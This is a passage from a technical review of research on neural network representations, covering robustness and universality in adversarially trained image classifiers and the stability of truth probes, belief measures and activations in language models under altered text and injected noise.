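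In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found evidence that adversarial training pushes all networks towards the same representations, which would let a researcher study one robust network and apply the findings to the others. They first argued that CKA on ordinary images overstates how similar two networks are. Jones's article *a better index of similarity* gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the networks respond to the same pictures even though they rely on different features.

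To solve this, they started with a seed image, such as a toucan, and a target image of a different class, such as a cat, and changed the seed until one network gave it nearly the same representation as the target. For the network that detects tails, the result would be a toucan with a cat's tail. A network that detects ears would not respond to it. The method resembles the attack on hidden layers by Sabour and colleagues, but does not limit how far the image may change.

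Nine network designs had an average pairwise CKA of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and much lower scores on the altered pictures, called inverted images. The scores on inverted images rose as the networks became more robust, and Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations whatever their design.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar measure at the same time. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the representation the same. Their measure, STIR, starts with a reference network m₁ and a set of images X. It then builds a second set X′, starting from random pixels, that m₁ represents almost identically, and checks whether another network m₂ also represents the two sets alike:

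STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA( m₂(X), m₂(X′) )

A score near 1 means that m₂ also ignores the differences that m₁ ignores. The score can change when the networks swap roles. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights.

| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR, both directions | Worst-case STIR, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
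| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two ordinary networks had slightly higher CKA similarity than the two robust ones, but the robust pair shared far more invariances as measured by STIR. In the mixed pair, the ordinary network scored 0.509 on images built for the robust one, while the robust network scored 0.405 on images built for the ordinary one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network has "bad" invariances that the robust network lacks.

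The worst-case scores come from a search for images that m₁ represents like the originals but m₂ represents as differently as possible. Every pair scored below 0.1 on these images, including the robust pair. Robust networks thus share invariances on typical constructed images, but a deliberate search can still find images on which they differ.

The adversarial training method also matters. The researchers trained the same architecture with standard adversarial training, with TRADES and with MART, another robust training method. The three networks had similar accuracy on clean and attacked images, but most comparisons between them gave STIR scores of only about 0.5. This limits the claim of universality and fits Su and colleagues' finding that standard adversarial training and TRADES arrange the classes differently.

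### A second test of universality

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim with more datasets and measures. It compared up to seven network designs on ImageNet, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. The networks had been trained against attacks with Euclidean budgets of up to 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet crop, changes each value by less than 1 per cent of its range.

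Besides CKA, they used three measures:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones, so five shared neighbours give 5/15, or 0.33.
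- Representation topology divergence compares how the points connect into clusters and loops.

On ImageNet, networks became more alike on all four measures as robustness increased, so the original result was not an artefact of CKA. On inverted images, this held for all three datasets. But on ordinary images from the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity rose significantly with robustness. Similarity was high at every level of robustness on the ImageNet subset and low on CIFAR-10. Uneven training may have contributed to the low CIFAR-10 scores, since the most robust networks' accuracy on clean images ranged from 57.5 to 86.1 per cent there.

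On ordinary images, robust networks agreed with one another on labels less often than ordinary networks did. This could be partly because robust networks make more mistakes, and two wrong answers can differ. Their accuracies also differ more, which lowers the maximum possible agreement. For example, the most robust ResNet-18 was 53.1 per cent accurate on ImageNet and the most robust version of a much larger network was 69.7 per cent accurate, so they could agree on at most 83.4 per cent of images. Klabunde and colleagues found that actual agreement was well below such limits. Agreement did increase with robustness when measured relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, but they consider the lowest value unrealistic.

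They then looked for the source of the disagreement. If it came from the representations, images that received different labels should have had less similar representations. These images had more similar representations than the others by CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure. But their Jaccard similarity was lower, by less than one neighbour out of ten.

This left the final layer to test. The researchers removed it from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new linear classifier on each network's representations. The new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the old ones. However, they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either robust or ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included ResNet-18. The networks' representations therefore had more in common than the original classifiers' outputs suggested. But the researchers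 trained the new classifiers on clean rather than attacked images, which could account for some of the increase in agreement.

### Compatible for accuracy but not for robustness

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, compared networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. They kept both sets of layers fixed and trained an affine map between them to translate the first network's representations into a form the second could use. If the combined network works, the two representations are compatible for that purpose.

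On CIFAR-10, robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks were compatible for classifying clean images, wherever Balogh and Jelasity joined them. But the combined network was generally not robust to attack, even when the researchers trained the map between the two networks on attacked images. The main exception was when the robust network supplied all but the last few layers. The researchers suggest this is because representations near the output already form class clusters, which are easy to match. Two robust networks could form a robust combination if the map was trained on attacked images.

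They also inserted a map into a single robust network and trained only the map, using clean images. At almost every position, the map made the network more accurate on clean images. When it was in the first half of the network, it also removed much of the network's resistance to attack. The layers before the map still produced exactly the same representations, so robustness depends on how later layers use a representation as well as on how stable it is. This might explain why the new classifiers that Klabunde and colleagues trained were less robust.

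### Representations that stay the same when they should change

A network that gave every image the same representation would be perfectly stable under attack but useless. As Nanda and colleagues note, it would also share every invariance of any other network. A measure of stability should therefore account for whether the network still distinguishes between images. Normalised displacement does this by dividing how far a representation moves by the typical distance between the representations of clean images. In the study by Ismalej and colleagues, this typical distance was 23.1 in networks trained with FGSM at 16/255 and 31.0 in undefended networks, so unnormalised displacement would have exaggerated the benefit of training.

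Some invariance is unavoidable. The first layer of those networks turns 784 pixels into 128 weighted sums, so there are at least 656 independent directions in which the pixels can change without altering the sums or anything later layers compute from them. Training influences which directions these are. The invariance becomes a fault if changes in those directions turn one digit into another.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that changes of this kind do not alter classifiers' predictions. They built invertible networks, which can reconstruct an image exactly from their full output. Only some of the output numbers, the class scores, determine the predicted class. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like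 the second image but had the class scores of the first.

Researchers could change the class content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing an invertible network's class scores. Since an invertible network never merges two inputs, its output still contained the information about the true class, but the readout did not use it. The researchers attributed this partly to the standard training loss, which does little to make a network use further evidence once a few cues are enough to predict the label.

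Adversarial training can create the same fault if its budget is large enough to change the correct answer, because it trains the network to give the same answer for every image within the budget. On a handwritten digit, a Euclidean budget of 3 would let an attacker turn nine pixels from black to white, which might close a gap in a stroke and make a different digit. A network that learned to ignore this change would score well on a standard robustness test, because the test counts the original label as correct for every image within the budget.

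*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could recognise model metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. People often could not recognise metamers made to match late stages. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but the networks' invariances still differed from people's.

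Klabunde and colleagues point out that the inverted images Jones and colleagues used are also metamers. They add that networks of the same design can recognise one another's metamers from early layers, and that adversarial training improves this recognition. The result is consistent with the STIR scores, which were higher between robust networks than between ordinary ones.

Robustness is a poor guide to whether a network represents images as biological vision does. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks based on primate brain recordings, human behaviour or engineering tasks, then attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255. Average similarity to the brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7 per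 cent at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy at the larger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure responses to texture or whether a model recognises objects by shape rather than texture.

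## Language models on misspelled, reworded and unfamiliar statements

If a language model represents truth independently of wording, its representations of true and false statements should stay separable after someone misspells the statements, rearranges their clauses or translates them. In experiments, the representations often become harder to separate, and researchers have difficulty telling whether the model no longer represents the fact or the probe fails to detect it.

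### Truth directions

A truth direction is a direction in representation space along which true statements separate from false ones. The simplest way to find one is to average the representations of some true statements and subtract the average for some false ones:

θ = mean h(true) − mean h(false)

The dot product h·θ then gives a score for any new statement. If the true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), θ is (4, 0). The second coordinate, which might record the topic, therefore has no effect on the score. The midpoint between the two averages scores 12, and statements that score higher count as true.

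Marks and Tegmark introduced this method, which they called mass-mean probing, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They plotted representations, trained probes and intervened on models' internal states, and concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies truth, so an intervention is necessary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, intervened on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the last token's representation forwards or backwards along a truth direction. They then compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, because a direction that affects both equally has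 no specific connection with truth.

The standardised difference was 0.155 for mass-mean directions, 0.411 for a method that also models whether a statement is negated, and 0.439 for the paper's own probe, sAwMIL (explained later in this section). These scores are absolute values, so chance alone would make them positive, and the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

### Retraining the probe on altered text

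Haller and colleagues tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest dataset, True-False, contains plain statements on six topics such as cities and animals. They made further statements by pairing exam questions with candidate answers from three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects; OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

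They altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random character changes per statement.
- Punctuation noise: a stray symbol after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Reordering: a program rearranged clauses in the style of the film character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Translation: a translation model produced French and Spanish versions.
- Negation: a program inserted "not" or its equivalent.

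For each altered version of a dataset, they trained new probes on some of the statements and tested them on the rest. One probe was linear and the other a small neural network with three hidden layers. They also used P(True), which needs no probe. For this, they gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

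On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Typos, punctuation noise and reordering lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to the rise in the statements' average perplexity. Translation lowered it more, even though perplexity hardly changed. Negation did not affect perplexity or the AUC of the retrained probes, but it lowered the AUC of P(True).

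For each combination of model and dataset, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of the dataset. A more negative slope means that separability falls faster as perplexity rises. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
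| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

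The slope is negative in 38 of the 40 cases, and the two positive slopes are no larger than their standard errors. The Gemma models may appear robust only because their probes did no better than chance on the original text. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on every dataset, as would be expected if its AUC started at chance and could fall no further.

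Haller and colleagues also measured familiarity without relying on a model's predictions, by counting how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in OLMo's training text. AUC again fell as the sequences became rarer. They describe this effect as stronger than the one for perplexity, but the perplexity slopes they compare it with match those for Llama 3.1 8B, not OLMo. The two kinds of slope also have different units, so their sizes do not show which measure of familiarity is better.

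### The units of the slope

Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised but do not say what they standardised. With one predictor, standardising both variables makes the slope equal to the correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1, so it cannot produce their values of −1.76 and −5.30. Standardising perplexity alone cannot produce them either if AUC runs from 0 to 1, because AUC would have to change by more than its full range for each standard deviation of perplexity. The figures would make sense as unstandardised slopes, in percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity. A slope of −1.76 would then mean that AUC falls by 0.176 when average perplexity rises by 10.

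The choice of unit affects comparisons between topics. Suppose the same typos triple the perplexity of two topics and reduce AUC by 20 percentage points in both. If one topic's perplexity rises from 5 to 15, it loses 2 points per unit of perplexity. If the other topic's perplexity rises from 20 to 60, it loses 0.5 points per unit and looks four times as robust. The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU topics partly follow this pattern.

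| Topic | Original perplexity | Average length | Original AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 110.8 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High school world history | 8.50 | 238.4 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
| Clinical knowledge | 11.53 | 19.0 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
| Virology | 15.16 | 21.9 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Marketing | 15.44 | 27.3 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.03 | 22.2 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.29 | 18.6 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

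Haller and colleagues were surprised that topics with low perplexity, which the model presumably saw often in training, were not more robust. They suggest that more training text may do little to make knowledge robust. But measuring robustness as a slope per unit of perplexity would make familiar topics look fragile even if they lost no more AUC than others. Using the logarithm of perplexity would remove this effect. Another likely cause of the shallow slopes for virology and electrical engineering is that their AUCs start at 0.59 and 0.64, which leaves little room to fall.

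The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. With the non-linear probe on True-False, the slopes were −0.45, −0.43 and −1.53 for the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the largest model looked much less robust. But larger models usually predict text better, and the same loss of AUC gives a steeper slope over a narrower range of perplexities.

Haller and colleagues left the 1-billion-parameter model out of this comparison because its AUC started at only 0.59, which they say would make its slope misleadingly shallow. Its P(True) slope is shallow, at −0.12, but its non-linear probe has a slope of −0.71, steeper than those of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models.

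### Questions the model answers correctly

A model may fail to separate true and false statements because it never knew the facts. To check for this, Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the usual benchmark format. AUC was higher on this subset but fell at least as fast as on the full set. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 on the subset and −0.53 on all questions, while the slope for P(True) was −0.67 on the subset and −0.59 on all questions.

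Both slopes for the full set are much shallower than the −1.76 in the table of models. That figure covers 11 MMLU topics, including three history topics with long source passages and slopes of about −2. The choice of topics probably explains the difference.

The filter shows that the model could correctly answer a normally worded question, but not whether it could still answer the misspelled or translated versions, on which the probe did worse. If the model still answered those correctly, the fact must have been available somewhere in its computation even though the probe could not read it from the statement.

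### Is the knowledge itself brittle?

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models have shallow knowledge tied to the phrasings in their training data. Because the researchers retrained their probes, a simple rotation of the representations cannot explain the loss of AUC. But a retrained probe can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge.

Comparing probes with P(True) is a useful check because both use the same perplexities for any one model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, P(True)'s slope was slightly steeper than the non-linear probe's on OpenBookQA and MMLU, and much steeper on TruthfulQA. The model's own judgments therefore deteriorated too, which supports the conclusion that its knowledge is brittle.

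With Llama 3.1 70B, the result was the opposite on all four datasets. The slope was −1.53 for the non-linear probe and −0.37 for P(True) on True-False, and −5.30 and −0.92 on MMLU. Unless P(True) started from a much lower AUC, the large model kept information about truth that it could use in its answers but that the probe did not detect. The model's input also differs between the two methods, since P(True) uses a question and the probe uses a bare statement that doesn't prompt the model to assess its truth.

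The size of each probe's training set may also matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the non-linear probe has over a million weights in its first layer, and the researchers trained it for five passes over the data. The 70-billion-parameter model's representations are twice as long, which doubles the number of first-layer weights. A probe needs more examples when the statements are noisy, so a lower AUC might reflect a shortage of examples. Researchers could test this by adding training statements and checking whether the AUC on altered text keeps rising after the AUC on clean text has levelled off.

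For each model and probe, Haller and colleagues tested several layers (six in most models), chose the one that worked best on the original statements, and used that layer for every altered version. A model may need more layers to identify a misspelled name than a correctly spelled one. If the truth of the altered statement became readable only a few layers later, a probe at the original layer would not detect it.

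The probes also read only the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to this because a statement's truth value is settled at the word that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and the model may not carry the signal on to the full stop. Reordering the sentence changes which word completes it, and with punctuation noise the last token may be a stray symbol. The evidence that this matters is mixed, however. A three-way classifier that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on only the last tokens did about as well on clean statements as sAwMIL, which reads every token. Repeating the experiment on altered text with sAwMIL would show how much of the loss comes from reading only the last token.

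### Faults in the altered statements

Haller and colleagues treat typos, reordering and translation as changes that preserve meaning, but they made these changes automatically, so some may have altered the meaning. A single wrong letter can turn Iran into Iraq. More often, a typo makes a name impossible to identify with confidence, and translation software can garble a technical term.

Such errors limit the AUC that any probe can reach. If a share q of the statements in each class has changed truth value, a perfect readout of truth scored against the old labels will have an AUC of 1 − q. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the limit is 0.90. If these statements have instead become meaningless, so that a readout can do no better than chance on them, the limit is 1 − q/2, or 0.95 for the same 10 per cent. An experimenter could estimate q by having speakers of the language judge a sample of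 the altered statements.

The French and Spanish versions may have lost so much AUC without a clear rise in perplexity because of translation errors, or because the model learned some facts better in English. Perplexity is also unreliable across languages because it averages over tokens. A tokeniser built mainly for English splits foreign words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict from the first, so perplexity per token can be low even when whole words are hard to predict. The translation result shows that perplexity does not capture everything that reduces separability, which weakens the claim that unfamiliarity is the cause.

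The negation result may not show that structure persists. Haller and colleagues note that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones in earlier work, and they conclude from their own retrained probes that the problem was in the old probes, not the representations. But every statement in their negated set contains a negation, so a retrained probe could detect whether the underlying positive claim is true and reverse the answer. It would reach the same AUC even if the model did not represent the effect of the negation, or if the program had failed to negate some of the statements. A stricter test would use one probe on a mix of negated and ordinary statements.

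### A signal for neither true nor false

The probes discussed so far must place every statement on a scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a model may have too little support for either a statement or its negation, for example when the statement is about a city the model has never encountered. Their probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), distinguishes true, false and neither.

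The method treats a statement as a bag of token representations, only a few of which carry the signal. To build the truth detector, it first trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin, to separate the most informative tokens in true statements from all other tokens. It then relabels each token, marking it positive only if it has one of the highest scores and belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim. Finally, the method trains a second support vector machine on these new labels.

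The detectors for "false" and "neither" follow the same procedure, and a softmax function converts the three scores into probabilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to return a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If the set contains both "true" and "neither", the probe cannot reliably distinguish between them for that statement.

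sAwMIL was tested on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that they would be neither true nor false to the model. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these statements true or false. sAwMIL put them in a separate class and also transferred better between subjects.

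Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line. They measured the effective rank of the directions for truth and falsehood, which is 1 when the two lie on a single line and 2 when they are at right angles. The directions from sAwMIL averaged 1.93.

A third class could explain this figure. If the averages of the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the detectors' directions would point to its corners, 120 degrees apart. Two directions at that angle have an effective rank of 1.93 by the usual definition. The result therefore implies that "neither" statements lie away from the line between true and false, but not that a model stores truth and falsehood separately.

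It is also unclear what the third signal represents. The "neither" statements contain invented names, to which models assign very low probability, so the detector might be responding to unfamiliar words rather than to missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their statements need further validation as examples of unknown or ambiguous facts. Testing the detector on statements with familiar words but no settled truth value, such as predictions about next year's weather in Riga, would help distinguish these explanations.

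### Changing the definition of truth

Researchers have also tested truth directions without changing any input. They kept the models' representations fixed, relabelled a group of "neither" statements as true, and retrained sAwMIL to separate true from not true. They then counted how many ordinary statements the new probe labelled differently. This test changes the definition of truth that the probe has to learn and measures how far the boundary must move to include the new group. It does not measure whether a model can cope with unusual text.

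In the original experiment on 16 models, relabelling statements about invented entities changed 40.6 per cent of the labels for word definitions. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as Smallville being in Kansas, changed about 9 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that unfamiliar content disrupts the representation of truth much more than familiar fiction does.

A revised version of the experiment with 21 models supports a much weaker conclusion. For word definitions, the figures were 15.0 per cent for invented entities and 12.3 per cent for fiction. The share of statements that changed from true to not true, the more serious error, was almost the same (4.1 and 4.2 per cent). Fiction caused more of these changes than invented entities for cities (2.1 against 0.7 per cent) but fewer for medicines (1.7 against 2.7 per cent). The models' answers were less stable than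 the probes' labels. When the researchers presented invented statements as true in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted.

The choice of probe mattered more than the type of statement. When the researchers labelled random vectors as true, as a control, sAwMIL reclassified 3.9 per cent of the word-definition statements from true to not true, while a mass-mean probe reclassified 73.3 per cent. The statements' representations were the same for both probes, so this instability came from the mass-mean probe, whose direction depends directly on the average of everything labelled true.

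### One direction for every task?

A probe can work as a general lie detector only if its truth direction holds across subjects and tasks. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on one of their three subjects and tested them on the other two. The simpler probes, trained to separate only true from false, transferred poorly.

The best layer to probe also varies. Truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning tasks, and how well they work depends on the level of difficulty. Even adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changes the geometry and affects how well a probe transfers. A frozen probe can therefore fail on ordinary text if the prompt or task has changed. Experimenters who test misspelled statements need to keep the instructions the same and search the layers again for each version.

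Most of this research uses single statements, not conversations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say they did not test conversations with several turns, models above 14 billion parameters or languages other than English.

### Beliefs in the context of other statements

A statement can keep its exact wording and still appear in an unfamiliar context. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied this case in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They count a statement P as a belief if sAwMIL labels it true. They then put each statement x that the model does not reject in front of it, in the form "Given x, P.", and use another probe to estimate the probability of P. The stability of the belief is

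γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

where t is the lowest probability of "true" that any of the model's beliefs in that subject has on its own. If a belief stays above t after 88 of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88. That was also the typical average for statements about cities. The figure was 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines.

A belief's initial probability explained only 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in stability between statements. The remaining variation was partly shared between models, so a belief that was unusually fragile for its probability in one model tended to be so in others, although the typical correlations were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues caution that some of this agreement could come from the test itself, because all the models saw the same statements and were read with the same kind of probe.

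They also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar initial probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). This result connects a measurement of the representations to the models' behaviour, which a probe score alone does not do.

The threshold t makes the scores for different subjects hard to compare. Because t equals the probability of the weakest belief, a single borderline statement can lower it and make every other belief in that subject look more stable. Adding "Given x" also changes the format of the text, so a belief might appear to weaken whatever x is. Putting a meaningless phrase of the same length before P would show how much of the change comes from the format.

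### Harder inputs and sparser representations

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for a general change in representations as inputs become harder, without using probes or truth labels. They took the last token's representation at the final layer and measured how much of its total squared size comes from its largest entries:

S(k) = sum of hᵢ² over the largest k per cent of entries / sum of all hᵢ²

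In models from the Qwen and Llama families, representations were sparser on average for harder mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions with more answers, and longer contexts. They were also sparser when the context contradicted what the model had learned. In Qwen2.5-3B, such contradictions raised the share held by the largest 5 per cent of entries, a measure of sparsity, by about 0.06. The trend is clear in averages over many questions but noisy for single ones, and it appears mainly in the final layer.

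Some of these comparisons change the prompt's length as well as its difficulty. A question with 20 possible answers is longer than the same question with 10, and longer context is one of the forms of difficulty that Jin and colleagues study. If true and false contexts are about equally long, length is less likely to explain the effect of contradictory contexts.

To investigate the cause, Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial set of facts and rules. Its representations first became sparser, as it selected useful features, and then denser, as it learned the data well. Its representations of inputs beyond what it had learned well remained comparatively sparse. The pattern appeared only in models that had enough capacity and were trained for long enough, which suggests that it comes from learning rather than from the transformer's design alone.

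This differs from the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues observed in image classifiers, because multiplying a whole representation by a constant does not change S(k). However, S(k) depends on the choice of coordinates. For k = 50, the representation (1, 0) has a sparsity of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has a sparsity of 0.5, even though such a rotation need not change the model's output.

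Sparser representations are also not necessarily less separable. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) both have 99 per cent of their squared length in the first entry, but the sign of the second still distinguishes them. Jin and colleagues did not test whether truth becomes harder to read as sparsity rises, so their result does not show whether the misspelled statements lost their truth values or only became harder to probe. Measuring sparsity and the AUC of retrained probes on the same altered statements would show whether the two change together.

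## Language models under activation noise and hostile text

Rewording a statement changes both its content and how familiar it is to the model, and experimenters have trouble separating the two effects. They can avoid this by leaving the text alone and changing the activations directly, which lets them control the size and direction of the change. Hostile text is a harder case because an attacker's instructions add new content to the input.

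### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mixed the representations of two prompts. They took the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other, and replaced A with A + α(B − A). At α = 0 this is the first prompt's representation, and at α = 1 it is the second's. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the last layer's representation F had moved:

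d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

For prompts with different likely continuations, d stayed almost flat, jumped near the middle and then flattened again. It would have risen in a straight line if the later layers passed on every change in proportion. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that a small step across a region's edge can change the output a lot.

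Training seems to produce the regions. In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was steeper in larger models and in models that had trained for longer. Untrained networks gave nearly straight lines. Mixing the representations after the seventh layer instead of the first produced a smoother jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

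The flat stretches suggest that later layers absorb small errors. However, the experiment moved activations only towards another prompt's representation, so it doesn't show how much random noise a model tolerates. Within a flat stretch, many different activations lead to almost the same output. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which rules out only exact mergers between real prompts, and most of the mixtures do not correspond to any prompt.

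For similar prompts, such as two ending in "breathtaking" and "spectacular", d rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. A straight line is weak evidence for that, since untrained networks produce one too. The curves also plot d(α) as a fraction of d(1), so they don't show whether the total change was small, as it should be within a stable region.

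### Detecting noise in activations

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested whether models can detect random disturbances to their activations. They disturbed the attention and feed-forward outputs in every layer, but only at the tokens of one sentence. They used either dropout, which sets each number to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p to keep the average the same, or Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

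Dropout grows with the activations and Gaussian noise does not. If a component's output is the vector v, the average squared length of the change that dropout makes is

p/(1 − p) · ‖v‖²

At p = 0.5, the change typically has the same magnitude as v. Gaussian noise added to a vector of n numbers typically has magnitude σ√n, regardless of the vector's magnitude.

In the first test, researchers showed a model two sentences, disturbed one of them and asked the model which one they had disturbed. They ran at least 1,000 trials and took the model's most likely next token as its answer. With two options, guessing would score about 50 per cent. When the disturbance was strong enough, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and two Qwen3 models all scored around 80 per cent or more, and the Qwen models reached 100 per cent.

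A disturbance might make a model favour the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check for this, Fornasiere and colleagues kept the set-up but asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. The next table shows the range from the lowest disturbance strength that affected answers in the first test to the strength at which accuracy on the content questions fell below 95 per cent.

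| Model | Dropout rate p | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.011 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.105 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

A general preference for the disturbed sentence cannot explain the results within these ranges. Llama's range for Gaussian noise is almost empty, so the control provides little evidence about that case.

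The content questions are better evidence of surviving structure than the detection test. Near p = 0.58, dropout changed each component's output in Qwen3 32B by about 1.2 times the output's own length, yet the model could still tell what the sentences were about. It was probably helped by the token embeddings in the residual stream, which stayed intact, and by the partial cancellation of independent errors from many layers and tokens. But a model needs only coarse structure to distinguish a sentence about dogs from one about Montréal. The study did not test whether true and false statements stay separable under the same noise.

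Successful detection shows that the noise leaves a trace the model can use when processing later tokens, but not that the model has special knowledge of its own activations. The model might treat a disturbed sentence like garbled text and pick it as the odd one out. The prompts also encourage this by announcing a perturbation and including a prewritten reply in which the model says it is checking for signs of disruption.

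Naming the disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3 32B showed signs of being able to. Between the weakest and strongest disturbances, its accuracy rose from 96.2 to 99.2 per cent for dropout and from 4.3 to 15.5 per cent for noise. Its answer was almost always "dropout", so its average accuracy over the two kinds rose only from about 50 to 57 per cent. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter", it had no strong initial bias towards either and improved more. Unrelated labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not produce the same pattern.

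The models did better with labelled examples in the prompt, although part of the improvement may come from distinguishing strong disturbances from weak ones. After one example of each kind, Qwen3 32B scored 75.3 per cent with the strongest noise and weakest dropout, but 61.1 per cent when both were at their strongest. With nine examples of each, its average over all strengths exceeded 70 per cent. Olmo averaged slightly above 50 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from about 25 to 75 per cent because it tended to call the stronger disturbance "dropout" whichever kind it was.

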